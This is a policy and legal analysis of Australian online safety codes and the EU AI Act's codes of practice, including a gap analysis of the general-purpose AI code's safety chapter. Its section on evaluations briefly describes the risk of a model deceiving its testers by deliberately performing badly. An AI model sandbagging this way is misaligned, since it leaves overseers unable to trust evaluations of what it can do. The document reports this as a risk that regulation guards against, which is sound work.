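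The registered code also requires companies to review the risks before they add any feature that significantly increases them, and to tell eSafety about significant changes. These clauses may stay useful for longer than the ones on AI because they don't depend on anyone predicting the next feature. But they rely on the company to recognise that a feature is risky.

### The standards that replaced the refused codes

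After refusing a code she requested, the Commissioner may write a binding "industry standard" herself if she considers it necessary or convenient. She must consult the public first, and Parliament can disallow the standard. A standard is easier to enforce than a code because a company that breaks it faces a penalty even if it was not first directed to comply.

eSafety reused much of the refused messaging code in its draft standard, including definitions and the division of services by risk. It dropped the code's blanket exemption of end-to-end encrypted services from detecting known material. Under the draft standard, each service had to detect this material unless that was not technically feasible, in which case it had to explain why and take other action. An encrypted service could, for example, scan the parts that are not encrypted, such as usernames and the content of users' reports.

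Privacy advocates, as well as companies, objected to the standards. In *EFA's open letter*, Pane warned on behalf of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia that the standards could undermine encrypted communications and cloud storage.

The final standard partly meets this objection. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), a company does not have to build a systemic weakness into its service, and an encrypted service does not have to create a way to decrypt messages or "render methods of encryption used in the service less effective". The associations' first draft contained nearly the same words about encryption. eSafety objected to that clause in February 2023 because it also protected "other information security measures", which eSafety considered too broad. The industry lost its blanket exemption but kept much of the protection for encryption.

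Refusing codes delayed protection for users. The five codes registered in June 2023 took effect that December, but the two standards did not start until 22 December 2024 (eSafety, *LOG 141 Document Set*, 2025). For that year, users of email and file storage had neither the weak code nor the stronger standard. The gap is a real argument for accepting an imperfect code, and it may also explain why Inman Grant postponed her decision on the search code. The revised search code was ready in just over three months.

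A regulator that can write the rules has more leverage over industry than one that can only withhold approval. In the February letters, Inman Grant warned the associations that she intended to write a standard for any section of the industry whose code she refused. Five of the eight codes passed after one round of changes. The threat probably helped, though the associations also had a precise list of what to fix.

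### AI companions and the codes of 2025

In July 2024 eSafety requested a second set of codes, to protect children from pornography and from material on violence, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The negotiation went much like the first. In April 2025 Inman Grant told the associations that none of the nine drafts was good enough, and gave them until 20 May to resubmit. In June, eSafety announced that it would register three, for search engines, enterprise hosting and internet carriage. Inman Grant asked for improvements to the other six and said she would move to mandatory standards if they still fell short.

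One of her main concerns was AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. According to eSafety, the initial drafts did not cover them at all. The associations then added measures, but eSafety objected that these did not extend to companion features within messaging and social media services. The measures would have applied to a child's sexualised conversation with a chatbot in a separate app, but not to the same conversation with the same chatbot inside a messaging service. Having a separate code for each type of service leaves this kind of gap when a function moves from one type to another.

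There was little public evidence for acting. Inman Grant cited anecdotal reports from school nurses that children as young as ten were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, some of which directed them to harmful sexual acts. A regulator that has to consider emerging harms often has little more evidence than this, and waiting for a proper survey would have meant registering codes with a known gap.

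The associations returned the six codes to eSafety on 4 July, and eSafety registered them on 9 September 2025. *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, lists the start dates as 27 December 2025 for the first three codes and 9 March 2026 for the other six.

eSafety accepted more of the industry's reasoning this time. The associations argued that pornography sites should always have to check users' ages, while app stores and social media should have to do so only if they found their own risk to be high. Inman Grant had worried about self-assessed risk in 2023, and these codes still depend on it.

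### Who can challenge a registered code

The 2025 search engine code requires companies to check the ages of account holders, and a Senate committee opened an inquiry into it. In its submission, eSafety stressed that the industry drafts the codes and is responsible for their content. This is legally correct, but eSafety had suggested age checks for search engines in a July 2024 position paper, before the industry associations wrote their draft.

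Parliament can disallow a standard but not a code. An association can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review a refusal, but nobody can ask it to review a registration. The safeguards therefore mostly protect the industry from an overly strict regulator. Anyone who thinks a registered code is too weak or too intrusive has to persuade the Commissioner or Parliament to act.

Once a code has been registered for 180 days, the Commissioner can declare it deficient if it is "not operating to provide appropriate community safeguards". She must then give the association time to fix it, and can replace it with a standard if the association doesn't.

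Delia Rickard's independent review of the Act, completed in October 2024, recommended a statutory duty of care for online services, and the government agreed. If the duty became law, the Commissioner could assess a code against it as well as against a list of matters that her own office drew up.

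## How did the EU judge its codes of practice for AI?

Australia's online safety law gives the regulator little more than the phrase "appropriate community safeguards" to judge a code by. The AI Act is more specific. Article 56 sets out what a code for general-purpose models should contain and which duties an assessor must compare it with. The European Commission has assessed two codes under the Act and found both adequate: the GPAI Code in August 2025, and a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content (the labelling code) in July 2026.

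### What Article 56 requires

A code for general-purpose models must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires developers of all such models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Article 56(2) also lists issues for a code to address, including how detailed the training summary should be, which systemic risks exist, and how developers should assess and manage them.

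A code should also set specific objectives and contain measures to achieve them, including key performance indicators where appropriate. These are numbers that show whether a measure works, such as the share of serious incidents that a developer reports on time. The code should also take "due account" of all interested parties, "including affected persons" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). But the officials in charge only have to "aim to ensure" these things, so a code without indicators does not automatically fail.

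MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces Article 56(6) as it stood in 2025. That version required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covered Articles 53 and 55 and to publish their assessment of its adequacy. Separately, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity. Such an act goes through a committee of member state representatives, who can block it. Both assessments so far took place under this text, before the Digital Omnibus removed the option of general validity and limited the Board to an advisory role.

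If a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. This gave developers a reason to help with the code, as Australian companies had when Inman Grant threatened them with a standard. The EU's threat was probably less convincing, because the Commission would have had to start writing the rules just as the duties took effect.

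Article 56 leaves several questions open, probably because legislators wrote it in a hurry. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the negotiating positions of Parliament and the member states provided for codes of practice for these models. Negotiators added them during the final closed-door talks, apparently after France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that companies' own codes were better than untested legal rules.

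### How the experts drafted the GPAI Code

On 30 July 2024, before the Act had entered into force, the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the code. It received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. The code had to be ready by 2 May 2025.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office chose them as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups and did not pay them. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. The chairs did not have to seek consensus, as a committee writing a harmonised standard does, and they sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed.

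Developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. They attended dedicated workshops, while other participants were mostly limited to written comments and four plenary sessions in which few could speak. There are good reasons for this, since developers know the technology best, only they can sign the code, and Article 56 gives them a larger role than civil society. But it also means an assessor should look closely at any clause that became weaker after a workshop.

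It is hard for outsiders to trace how the code changed during drafting. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, then took another round of comments and published the final code on 10 July, more than two months late. They published no draft between March and July, when, according to some members of the European Parliament, weaker provisions were added. The chairs also signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from revealing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

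The December draft, which grew from 36 pages to 66, attached key performance indicators to its commitments, but the final code has none.

Besides organising meetings, the AI Office worked with the chairs throughout and gave them legal advice, sometimes together with other Commission departments. In a note in the December draft, it stressed that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that the experts' discussion of the term might belong in official guidelines instead.

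The AI Office itself also wrote the template for the training data summary, although Article 56(2) lists the summary among the issues the code should cover. All developers must use the template, whether or not they sign the code. A gap analysis of the code would therefore show a missing element under Article 53, but the omission is harmless because the binding template covers it.

### The opinion of 1 August 2025

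The Commission adopted its opinion, C(2025) 5361, 22 days after the experts published the code and one day before the duties took effect. The EDPB alone had taken fourteen weeks to review the EUCROF code.

According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission concluded that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It reasoned that the code sets clear objectives, fits the legal framework and offers practical tools, such as a form for documenting a model and appendices on types of risk and ways to mitigate them.

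The opinion also matches parts of the code with parts of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists several of these matches:

- The documentation and reporting provisions correspond to Annex XI, which sets out what technical documentation must contain.
- The provisions on serious incidents correspond to Article 55(1)(c).
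- The provisions on cybersecurity correspond to Article 55(1)(d).
- The provisions on testing, which include adversarial tests and simulations, correspond to Article 55(1) more generally.

This is a sound way to check whether the code covers what the law requires. The Commission would have noticed if the code had left out serious incidents. Part of the code is also easy to verify, because an official can see whether a developer has left a field in the documentation form empty.

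However, a code can cover everything the Act requires without its measures being sufficient. For example, a developer can have a procedure for reporting incidents whether it takes two days or a month to report them. To decide which procedure satisfies the Act, an assessor has to consider how quickly harm from a model could spread and what the AI Office could do with an early warning. CADE and Digital Policy Alert report no such reasoning in the opinion. They also mention no trial of the code at a developer, no evidence that the mitigations reduce risk, and no explanation of why the experts could safely drop provisions from earlier drafts. The reasons they do report concern the code's structure, clarity and tools, which a careful lawyer could check without knowing much about AI.

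The Commission acknowledged one weakness, the lack of formal key performance indicators, but considered the code's reporting commitments adequate for now, especially those on systemic risk. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* adds that the Commission encouraged exploring performance metrics and expanding the reporting obligations in future versions.

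The Commission's decision to accept a code without indicators is understandable. There was no agreed way to measure systemic risk, and developers can manipulate a bad measure. If a code rewarded developers for reporting few incidents, they would have a reason to look less hard for them. But without indicators, officials who monitor whether the code achieves its objectives have to rely on what developers choose to report.

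The opinion also states that signing the code does not replace a company's wider obligations under EU law, particularly on copyright. The code's copyright chapter helps a developer show that it has a copyright policy, as Article 53 requires, but a novelist can still sue the developer for copying her books. The AI Office is expected to coordinate updates at least every two years, and the Commission can reassess the code's adequacy before then.

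The AI Board confirmed the code's adequacy on the same day, in a separate document that the European Commission lists among the Board's publications. The AI Act gives the Board its own role in assessing codes, so its agreement was meant to be a second judgment. How much that judgment adds depends on how closely the member states had followed the drafting.

### An assessor that had helped to write the text

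A law professor who co-chaired the work on the code's copyright rules has since argued that the last steps were largely a formality. In the professor's view, the text of 10 July was already acceptable to everyone who mattered, including the developers and the Commission. Otherwise the companies could not have signed it, and the Commission and the Board could not have approved it, within three weeks.

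The argument comes from an insider who had no obvious reason to belittle the code and who sees its broad support as a source of legitimacy. The speed alone is weaker evidence, because officials who had already read three drafts only had to check what had changed since March. But the account shows a real problem with accountability, since nobody controlled the whole process and there was no formal vote. If a clause turns out to be too weak, the chairs can say that developers would not have signed a stronger one, the developers can say that they did not write it, and the Commission can say that it left the drafting to independent experts.

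The Commission's defenders could answer that scrutiny is most useful while the text can still change. In late July 2025, the Commission could only accept or reject the code, and rejection would have left developers without one when the duties took effect. An objection in March could lead to a better clause. The eSafety Commissioner's letters of February 2023 worked this way, and several Australian codes improved as a result.

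The AI Board had opportunities to object early. A European Commission timeline shows that the Board received a progress report on 10 December 2024 and Parliament invited the AI Office and the chairs for the following day. The Board discussed the third draft on 24 March 2025, according to the minutes in the Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). Members welcomed the recent changes, but several wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. The AI Office arranged a technical briefing on the draft for 3 April.

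The minutes don't record an objection to any particular clause. This may only reflect how the Board takes minutes, since one member commented at the same meeting on how detailed the minutes should be. The Board was also poorly placed to find faults. It and its steering group on general-purpose models took shape only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and no national authority was ready to contribute before drafting ended. At the March meeting, members said they had trouble finding technical expertise.

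Early involvement can therefore count as scrutiny, but outsiders need a record of it. eSafety published its letters, so anyone can compare what the regulator demanded with what the industry changed. Apart from the note in the December draft, the Commission's objections to the GPAI Code are mostly unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether its officials found serious faults early and had them corrected, or never looked for them.

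### What "approved" meant in 2025

Articles 53 and 55 allow developers to rely on an "approved" code, but in the summer of 2025 it was unclear which procedure counted as approval. A company deciding whether to sign needed to know if it could rely on the code on 2 August.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published eight days after the code, stated that developers could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. This reading is more sensible than one that requires general validity, and it matches the GDPR, which also separates approval from general validity. The lawyers who thought that a code needed general validity had some support in the text, because the word "approve" appears in the sentence on implementing acts. The Commission's own FAQ also seemed to support their reading.

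The law firm Latham & Watkins mixed up the two procedures in its *EU AI Act*, writing that the GPAI Code had general validity through its endorsement, although the Code had passed only the adequacy assessment. The European Commission (2026) also blurred the distinction in a press release on the labelling code, which referred to when the Commission and the Board "approve the Code as adequate".

### Signing, signing in part and refusing

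Twenty-six companies signed the GPAI Code at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

Article 56(7) allows a developer whose models do not pose systemic risk to sign only the parts of the code on Article 53. It does not mention developers signing the safety chapter without the chapters on transparency and copyright, but the Commission allowed this anyway. The decision is unlikely to reach a court, because companies benefit from the flexibility.

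If developers can sign one chapter and rely on it alone, the assessor has to check that each chapter is adequate without the others. For example, strengths in the transparency chapter could not excuse a weakness in the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Some members of Parliament complained that it did too little. Both could be right about different clauses, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the experts found the right level. Meta's objection would also not have been a reason to find the code inadequate, because the test under Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the Act's duties, and a code that adds further duties can still do that.

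In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that developers who don't sign the code justify their own measures with a gap analysis against it. These developers can also expect more requests for information, because the Commission knows less about how they work. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting fines.

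The code becomes the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. This saves the AI Office from assessing every method from scratch, but it favours methods that resemble the code. Suppose a developer controls a risk by never training its model on certain data, while the code assumes that developers test finished models for that risk. A clause-by-clause comparison would show a missing test. The AI Office would have to compare the resulting levels of safety to see that the developer may have met the duty in another way. Any faults in the code also carry over into the assessment, so a company that matches a clause that is too weak will look adequate.

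### How the labelling code differed

Article 50 of the AI Act addresses deception by requiring companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. It also requires those who use the systems, called deployers, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

Six independent experts led the drafting of the code for these duties, again under the AI Office. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026 and that the Board did the same the next day.

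| | GPAI Code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Commission opinion | 1 August 2025 | 8 July 2026 |
| Board assessment | 1 August 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
| Duties it addresses | Articles 53 and 55 | Article 50(2), (4) and (5) |
| Number of commitments | 12 | 8 |
| Start of the duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026, but 2 December for marking by older systems |
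| Main enforcer | Commission | National authorities |

The process was much the same, and the Board again saw the text before having to judge it. It reviewed the final version at its eighth meeting, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The assessment was easier, however, because Article 50(2) is much more precise than Article 55. Technical solutions for marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The section for providers in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) follows this wording closely, with a separate measure for each of the four qualities, so an assessor can check coverage from the table of contents.

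The Commission and the Board concluded that no single technique can yet satisfy all four requirements, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The code therefore generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

Suppose someone generates a picture of a politician at a riot. Signed metadata in the file can show which AI system made the picture, and the signature makes tampering detectable. But a screenshot of the picture won't contain the metadata. A watermark is part of the image itself, so it is more likely to survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it. The two techniques fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to require both. An assessor who argues this way is testing sufficiency, because the argument concerns what happens to a picture when a company follows the code.

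The finding also depends heavily on the words "as far as technically feasible". Faegre Drinker notes that robust marking is still limited, particularly for text, and the code has simpler requirements for content that can't carry embedded metadata. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection interoperable, six months after the legal duty began for new systems. This delay complies with the Act only if interoperable detection isn't feasible sooner. If it is, a company that waits until February could follow the code and still break the law.

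### Required and optional measures

The European Commission says in its FAQ that the labelling code distinguishes measures "required for compliance" with Article 50 from others that are "purely voluntary". The voluntary measures include supporting public literacy about marking and advancing the state of the art.

Separating required measures from optional ones addresses the kind of complaint Meta made about the GPAI Code. A company can see which measures it needs for compliance, and an assessor can ignore the optional ones when judging coverage. CENELEC's rules on Annex Z make the same distinction.

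An optional provision can also be a concession to critics. According to *Making AI transparency work*, by the law firm Clifford Chance, the first draft, of December 2025, set requirements for provenance chains, which record where content comes from and how people have changed it. It also required AI providers to build in functions that help deployers disclose deepfakes. Critics found the draft unworkable across so many different systems, and the experts later refined these and other provisions, removed them or made them optional.

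The experts were right to make those measures optional if Article 50 never required them. But if a deployer can't reliably disclose a deepfake without help from the provider's software, the code may have lost something needed to comply with the article. An assessor has to ask, for each optional measure, whether a company could skip it and still meet Article 50, because the final text shows only that the measure is recommended.

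The code also doesn't cover the duties in Article 50 to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine and to inform people when a system tries to recognise their emotions. The finding of adequacy doesn't extend to those duties, which official guidelines address instead.

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the labelling code by 18 November 2026, many more than the GPAI Code has. The numbers are not comparable, because Article 50 applies to thousands of organisations that use AI, and the labelling code's signatories include newspapers, advertising agencies and a central bank. They are also poor evidence of quality, since an undemanding code would be easier to sign. Meta had signed the labelling code's section for AI providers, which shows that the company doesn't object on principle to codes under the Act.

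A company may sign the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both, but it can't choose individual commitments within a section. A company that signs neither is in a harder position than one that rejects the GPAI Code because, as the European Commission explains, different market surveillance authorities will assess its measures individually. A Spanish authority could accept a method that an Irish one rejects. A signatory can rely on the same code throughout the Union, although Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) stresses that national authorities can still investigate signatories.

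### Can anyone challenge the opinions in court?

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU courts can annul acts of the Commission, but not "recommendations and opinions". The courts look at whether a document has binding legal effects, whatever it is called. In *Belgium v Commission* (case C-16/16 P), the Court of Justice refused in 2018 to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling because it had no such effects.

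An applicant could argue that the adequacy opinions are different, because developers could not demonstrate compliance by following the GPAI Code until the opinion on it was issued. But the opinion doesn't oblige anyone to follow the code or stop the Commission from finding that a signatory broke the Act, so a direct challenge would probably have failed. It's also too late to bring one, because the time limit of roughly two months has passed for both opinions.

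An indirect challenge is possible because a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU act is valid, even if nobody could have challenged the act directly. The Court confirmed this in 2021 in *Fédération bancaire française* (case C-911/19), which concerned guidelines from the European Banking Authority. The labelling code is more likely to reach the Court this way than the code for general-purpose models, because national authorities enforce Article 50. If a national authority fined a company after comparing it unfavourably with the code, the company could ask a national court to refer the question. The Commission imposes the fines for general-purpose models, so a developer would contest a fine before the EU courts and could challenge the use of the code there.

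The Court might also have to interpret a code. The co-chair who described the approval as a formality argues that an adequacy assessment makes a code part of EU law, as citation does for a harmonised standard. The comparison is plausible but not certain, because in *James Elliott* the Court relied on the standard's legal effects, which include a presumption of conformity that codes of practice lack.

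All these routes suit companies better than the people the Act protects. Someone who believes the GPAI Code is too weak can't ask a court to declare it inadequate. That person might sue a developer under another law, such as copyright, but the court could rule against the developer and leave the opinion in place, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The opinion matters most when the Commission decides whom to investigate. If the Commission looks mainly at whether signatories follow the code, it may never open a case over a harm the code fails to address.

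## Does the EU code for general-purpose AI cover the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk?

The most direct way to find harms that the GPAI Code doesn't address is to compare it with each element of Article 55(1) of the AI Act. Accounts of the Commission's 2025 opinion show which parts of the code the Commission matched with which parts of the Act, but not how it decided that the measures were strong enough. A gap analysis therefore has to start from the two texts.

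### Splitting the duty into elements

Article 55(1) has four lettered duties, and most of them contain more than one requirement. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, letter (a) requires developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A developer could meet the first requirement without the second, so an assessor should list them separately. Letter (b) covers risks that stem from developing a model as well as from releasing and using it, so a code that dealt only with released models would cover only part of that duty.

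The code's Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments. A developer writes a framework for managing risk (Commitment 1), identifies and analyses the systemic risks (2 and 3), and decides whether they are acceptable (4). It adds safety and security measures (5 and 6), reports on the model to the AI Office (7), assigns responsibility within the company (8), reports serious incidents (9) and keeps records (10). More detailed measures follow each commitment, and appendices contain a list of risks and the rules for evaluations and security.

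In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a line headed "Legal text" gives the legal basis of a commitment. For each of the first three commitments, that line cites Article 55(1) without specifying a lettered point, so a reader can't tell which duty the commitment is meant to satisfy. An imprecise row in a harmonised standard's Annex Z has the same fault.

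### Ten elements compared

Letter (b) does not mention deciding how much risk is acceptable. The table has a separate row for that decision because nobody can mitigate a risk without deciding when to stop.

| Element of Article 55(1) | Commitments | Coverage | Sufficiency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods | 3 | Yes | Likely | Partial |
| (a) Conduct and document adversarial testing | 3, 7, 10 | Yes | Likely | Partial |
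| (b) Assess systemic risks and their sources | 2, 3 | Yes | Likely | Partial |
| (b) Decide how far to reduce the risks | 1, 4 | Yes | Unclear | Weak |
| (b) Take measures that reduce them | 5, 8 | Yes | Unclear | Weak |
| (b) Deal with risks from development before release | 1, 4 | Yes | Unclear | Weak |
| (c) Track and document serious incidents | 9 | Yes | Likely | Partial |
| (c) Report them, with corrective measures, without undue delay | 9 | Yes | Likely | Good |
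| (d) Protect the model against theft and attack | 6 | Yes | Likely | Good |
| (d) Protect the physical infrastructure | 6 | Yes | Likely | Good |

The code covers all ten elements, and a developer that followed it would probably satisfy the Act on seven of them. But an outsider could readily verify compliance with the code on only three. The Commission could therefore correctly conclude that the code "adequately covers" Article 55, even though its officials would struggle to prove breaches of much of the code.

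The three weakest rows all belong to letter (b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Measure 5.1, for example, requires safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". CENELEC gives "sufficiently strong" as an example of the subjective phrases it bans from harmonised standards. The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard, from filtering training data to limiting access to vetted users, but only as examples. If a developer chose two and an official thought it needed four, the text would not settle the disagreement.

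Another assessor could reasonably grade several cells differently, and the totals depend on how finely the duty is divided. For example, the word "standardised" in letter (a) could have its own row, which the code would fail on coverage. The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations but mentions technical standards for them only as one of several ways to show that results are reproducible. The lack of a requirement to use such standards is understandable, since there is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The totals also count the locks on a data centre as much as the decision to release a dangerous model, so they can't replace the row-by-row grades.

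### Where the code is precise

The rows on incidents and security show that the experts could write clauses an official can check. Under Measure 9.3, a developer has two days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. To check compliance, an official mainly needs to know when the developer found out and when it reported.

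However, the official and the developer must first agree that the incident was serious. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. The code's list of categories helps, but it still uses the phrase "serious cybersecurity breach".

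The code lists specific security measures, including multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check at least every six months on who can access the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can replace many of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, but must justify the replacements to the AI Office.

Developers also set their own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers they defend against. Unlike the clause that let a kettle manufacturer choose its own maximum handle temperature, the code sets a minimum for this goal. It must cover insiders, as well as outside attackers with roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, several months of time and a budget of up to €1 million.

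The security commitment has one substantial exemption, for models less capable than some model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing them. But Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, and more models will qualify for the code's exemption as downloadable models improve. A strict assessor might therefore lower the grade for sufficiency.

### Can anyone repeat the evaluations?

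The checklist for harmonised standards suggests asking, for any clause, whether another laboratory could repeat the test and get the same result, and whether the company that has to meet the requirement can also define it.

Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 set out how developers should evaluate their models. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Their results must be accurate in the test setting (internal validity), be a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere (external validity), and be reproducible, so that other researchers who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

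Developers must also bring out everything the model can do, using methods at least as good as those of people who might misuse it. They must minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly.

This does not fully answer the first question, because the code makes the chosen test reproducible but leaves the choice of test largely to the developer. Suppose two developers with equally capable models want to know whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. One gives its model a multiple-choice virology quiz. The other runs what the code calls a human uplift study, in which some novices plan a harmless laboratory task with the model and others plan it with only a search engine.

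Both methods are on the code's list of examples, and each developer could document its test well enough for an outsider to repeat it. But the quiz might indicate a low risk and the study a high one. A kettle standard avoids this inconsistency by prescribing the test, so every manufacturer tilts the kettle to the same angle.

The AI Office could object that a quiz alone was not state of the art, but it would then have to show what was. The code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond "best practice", which is whatever developers of such models accept as best. The industry therefore helps set the baseline for its own evaluations, much as experienced traders do under the FCA's criterion for proper market conduct.

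A developer must send the AI Office a report on its model that includes all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an account of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for many more samples. The developer must also record why it relies on a particular practice and provide those reasons on request. These records give the word "appropriate" more meaning than it has in a clause that only tells a firm to test its product appropriately, so verifiability is partial rather than weak.

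The code is also fairly specific about testing. Evaluators should have, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years of directly relevant work experience. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, but a developer can go without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

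A developer can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The reference can be any model on the market before July 2025, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. So a developer can rely on a comparison with an old model that never went through the full assessment. The old model's record in use is some evidence of safety, but people may not have used it in ways that would reveal the risk in question.

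### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable?

Under Measure 4.1, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin and justifies its approach. Measure 4.2 then allows the developer to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

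Under the code, the developer defines the requirement it has to meet. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, describes developers as judging risks by "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria".

Suppose two developers each have a model that can break into a small company's network without human help. One sets its highest tier at the ability to attack small companies, so its framework requires extra safeguards before release. The other sets its highest tier at the ability to shut down a national power grid, and it releases its model without those safeguards. An inspector checking each company against its own framework will find no breach, although the second model poses a much greater risk to the public.

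CENELEC's rules would not allow such a clause in a harmonised standard. But the code requires more of developers than the kettle clause requires of manufacturers. Developers must explain to the AI Office in detail why the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. An official could therefore see where the second developer had set its tier and object.

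The code gives officials no independent standard for judging a developer's risk tiers, because it does not define "acceptable". Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. Developers must justify how their tiers ensure that risks are acceptable, but whether a risk is acceptable depends on the tiers. Article 55 does not resolve this circularity, because it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk either.

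Measure 3.4 of the code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it allows them to express the estimate with a word such as "moderate". One developer could use that word for a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and another for a one-in-a-million chance.

Earlier drafts gave more direction. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments on systemic risk, compared with ten in the final version. Drafters can merge commitments without weakening a code, but the law firm Paul, Weiss found that the final text also had less detail on what a developer's framework should contain and relied more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping for a "market-led consensus" and saw a lack of clarity until then. If such a consensus forms, the companies that must meet the requirement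 will have set it together.

### Would fixed thresholds work better?

The experts had good reasons not to write numerical limits into the code, and the AI Act illustrates one of them. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. Only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when legislators adopted it in 2024.

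In their statement on the final code, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter warned that there could be hundreds of such models within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. The European Commission now describes the threshold as "currently under review". Limits on a model's score on a particular test would probably go out of date even faster than the threshold, because tests tend to become too easy for new models.

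A weak clause also arguably does less damage in the GPAI Code than in a harmonised standard, because the code creates no presumption of conformity. A looser text lets developers adopt better methods as they appear, and one recital encourages this by recognising developers who achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The code is still far more specific than Article 55 alone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

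These arguments are good reasons to leave test scores out of the code, but they don't explain why the code leaves "acceptable" undefined. When no single limit suits every product, a harmonised standard can prescribe a method for calculating each product's limit, and a code could do the same. For example, it could cap the yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack that kills many people, and require developers to derive their tiers from that cap.

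Nobody can estimate such a probability for an AI model with any confidence, so two developers might still reach different results. But they would have to disagree about evidence, which an official could examine. At present they can also disagree, without saying so, about how many deaths are tolerable.

The lack of a presumption is also a limited safeguard, because it leaves the Commission free to act against a developer whose tiers are too lenient but does not help it prove that they are.

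### What other analyses have found

Most published comparisons use the code to look for gaps in companies' practices. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies' risk frameworks with Measures 4.2 (decisions to proceed), 8.1 (responsibilities) and 8.2 (resources). Its table lists a framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

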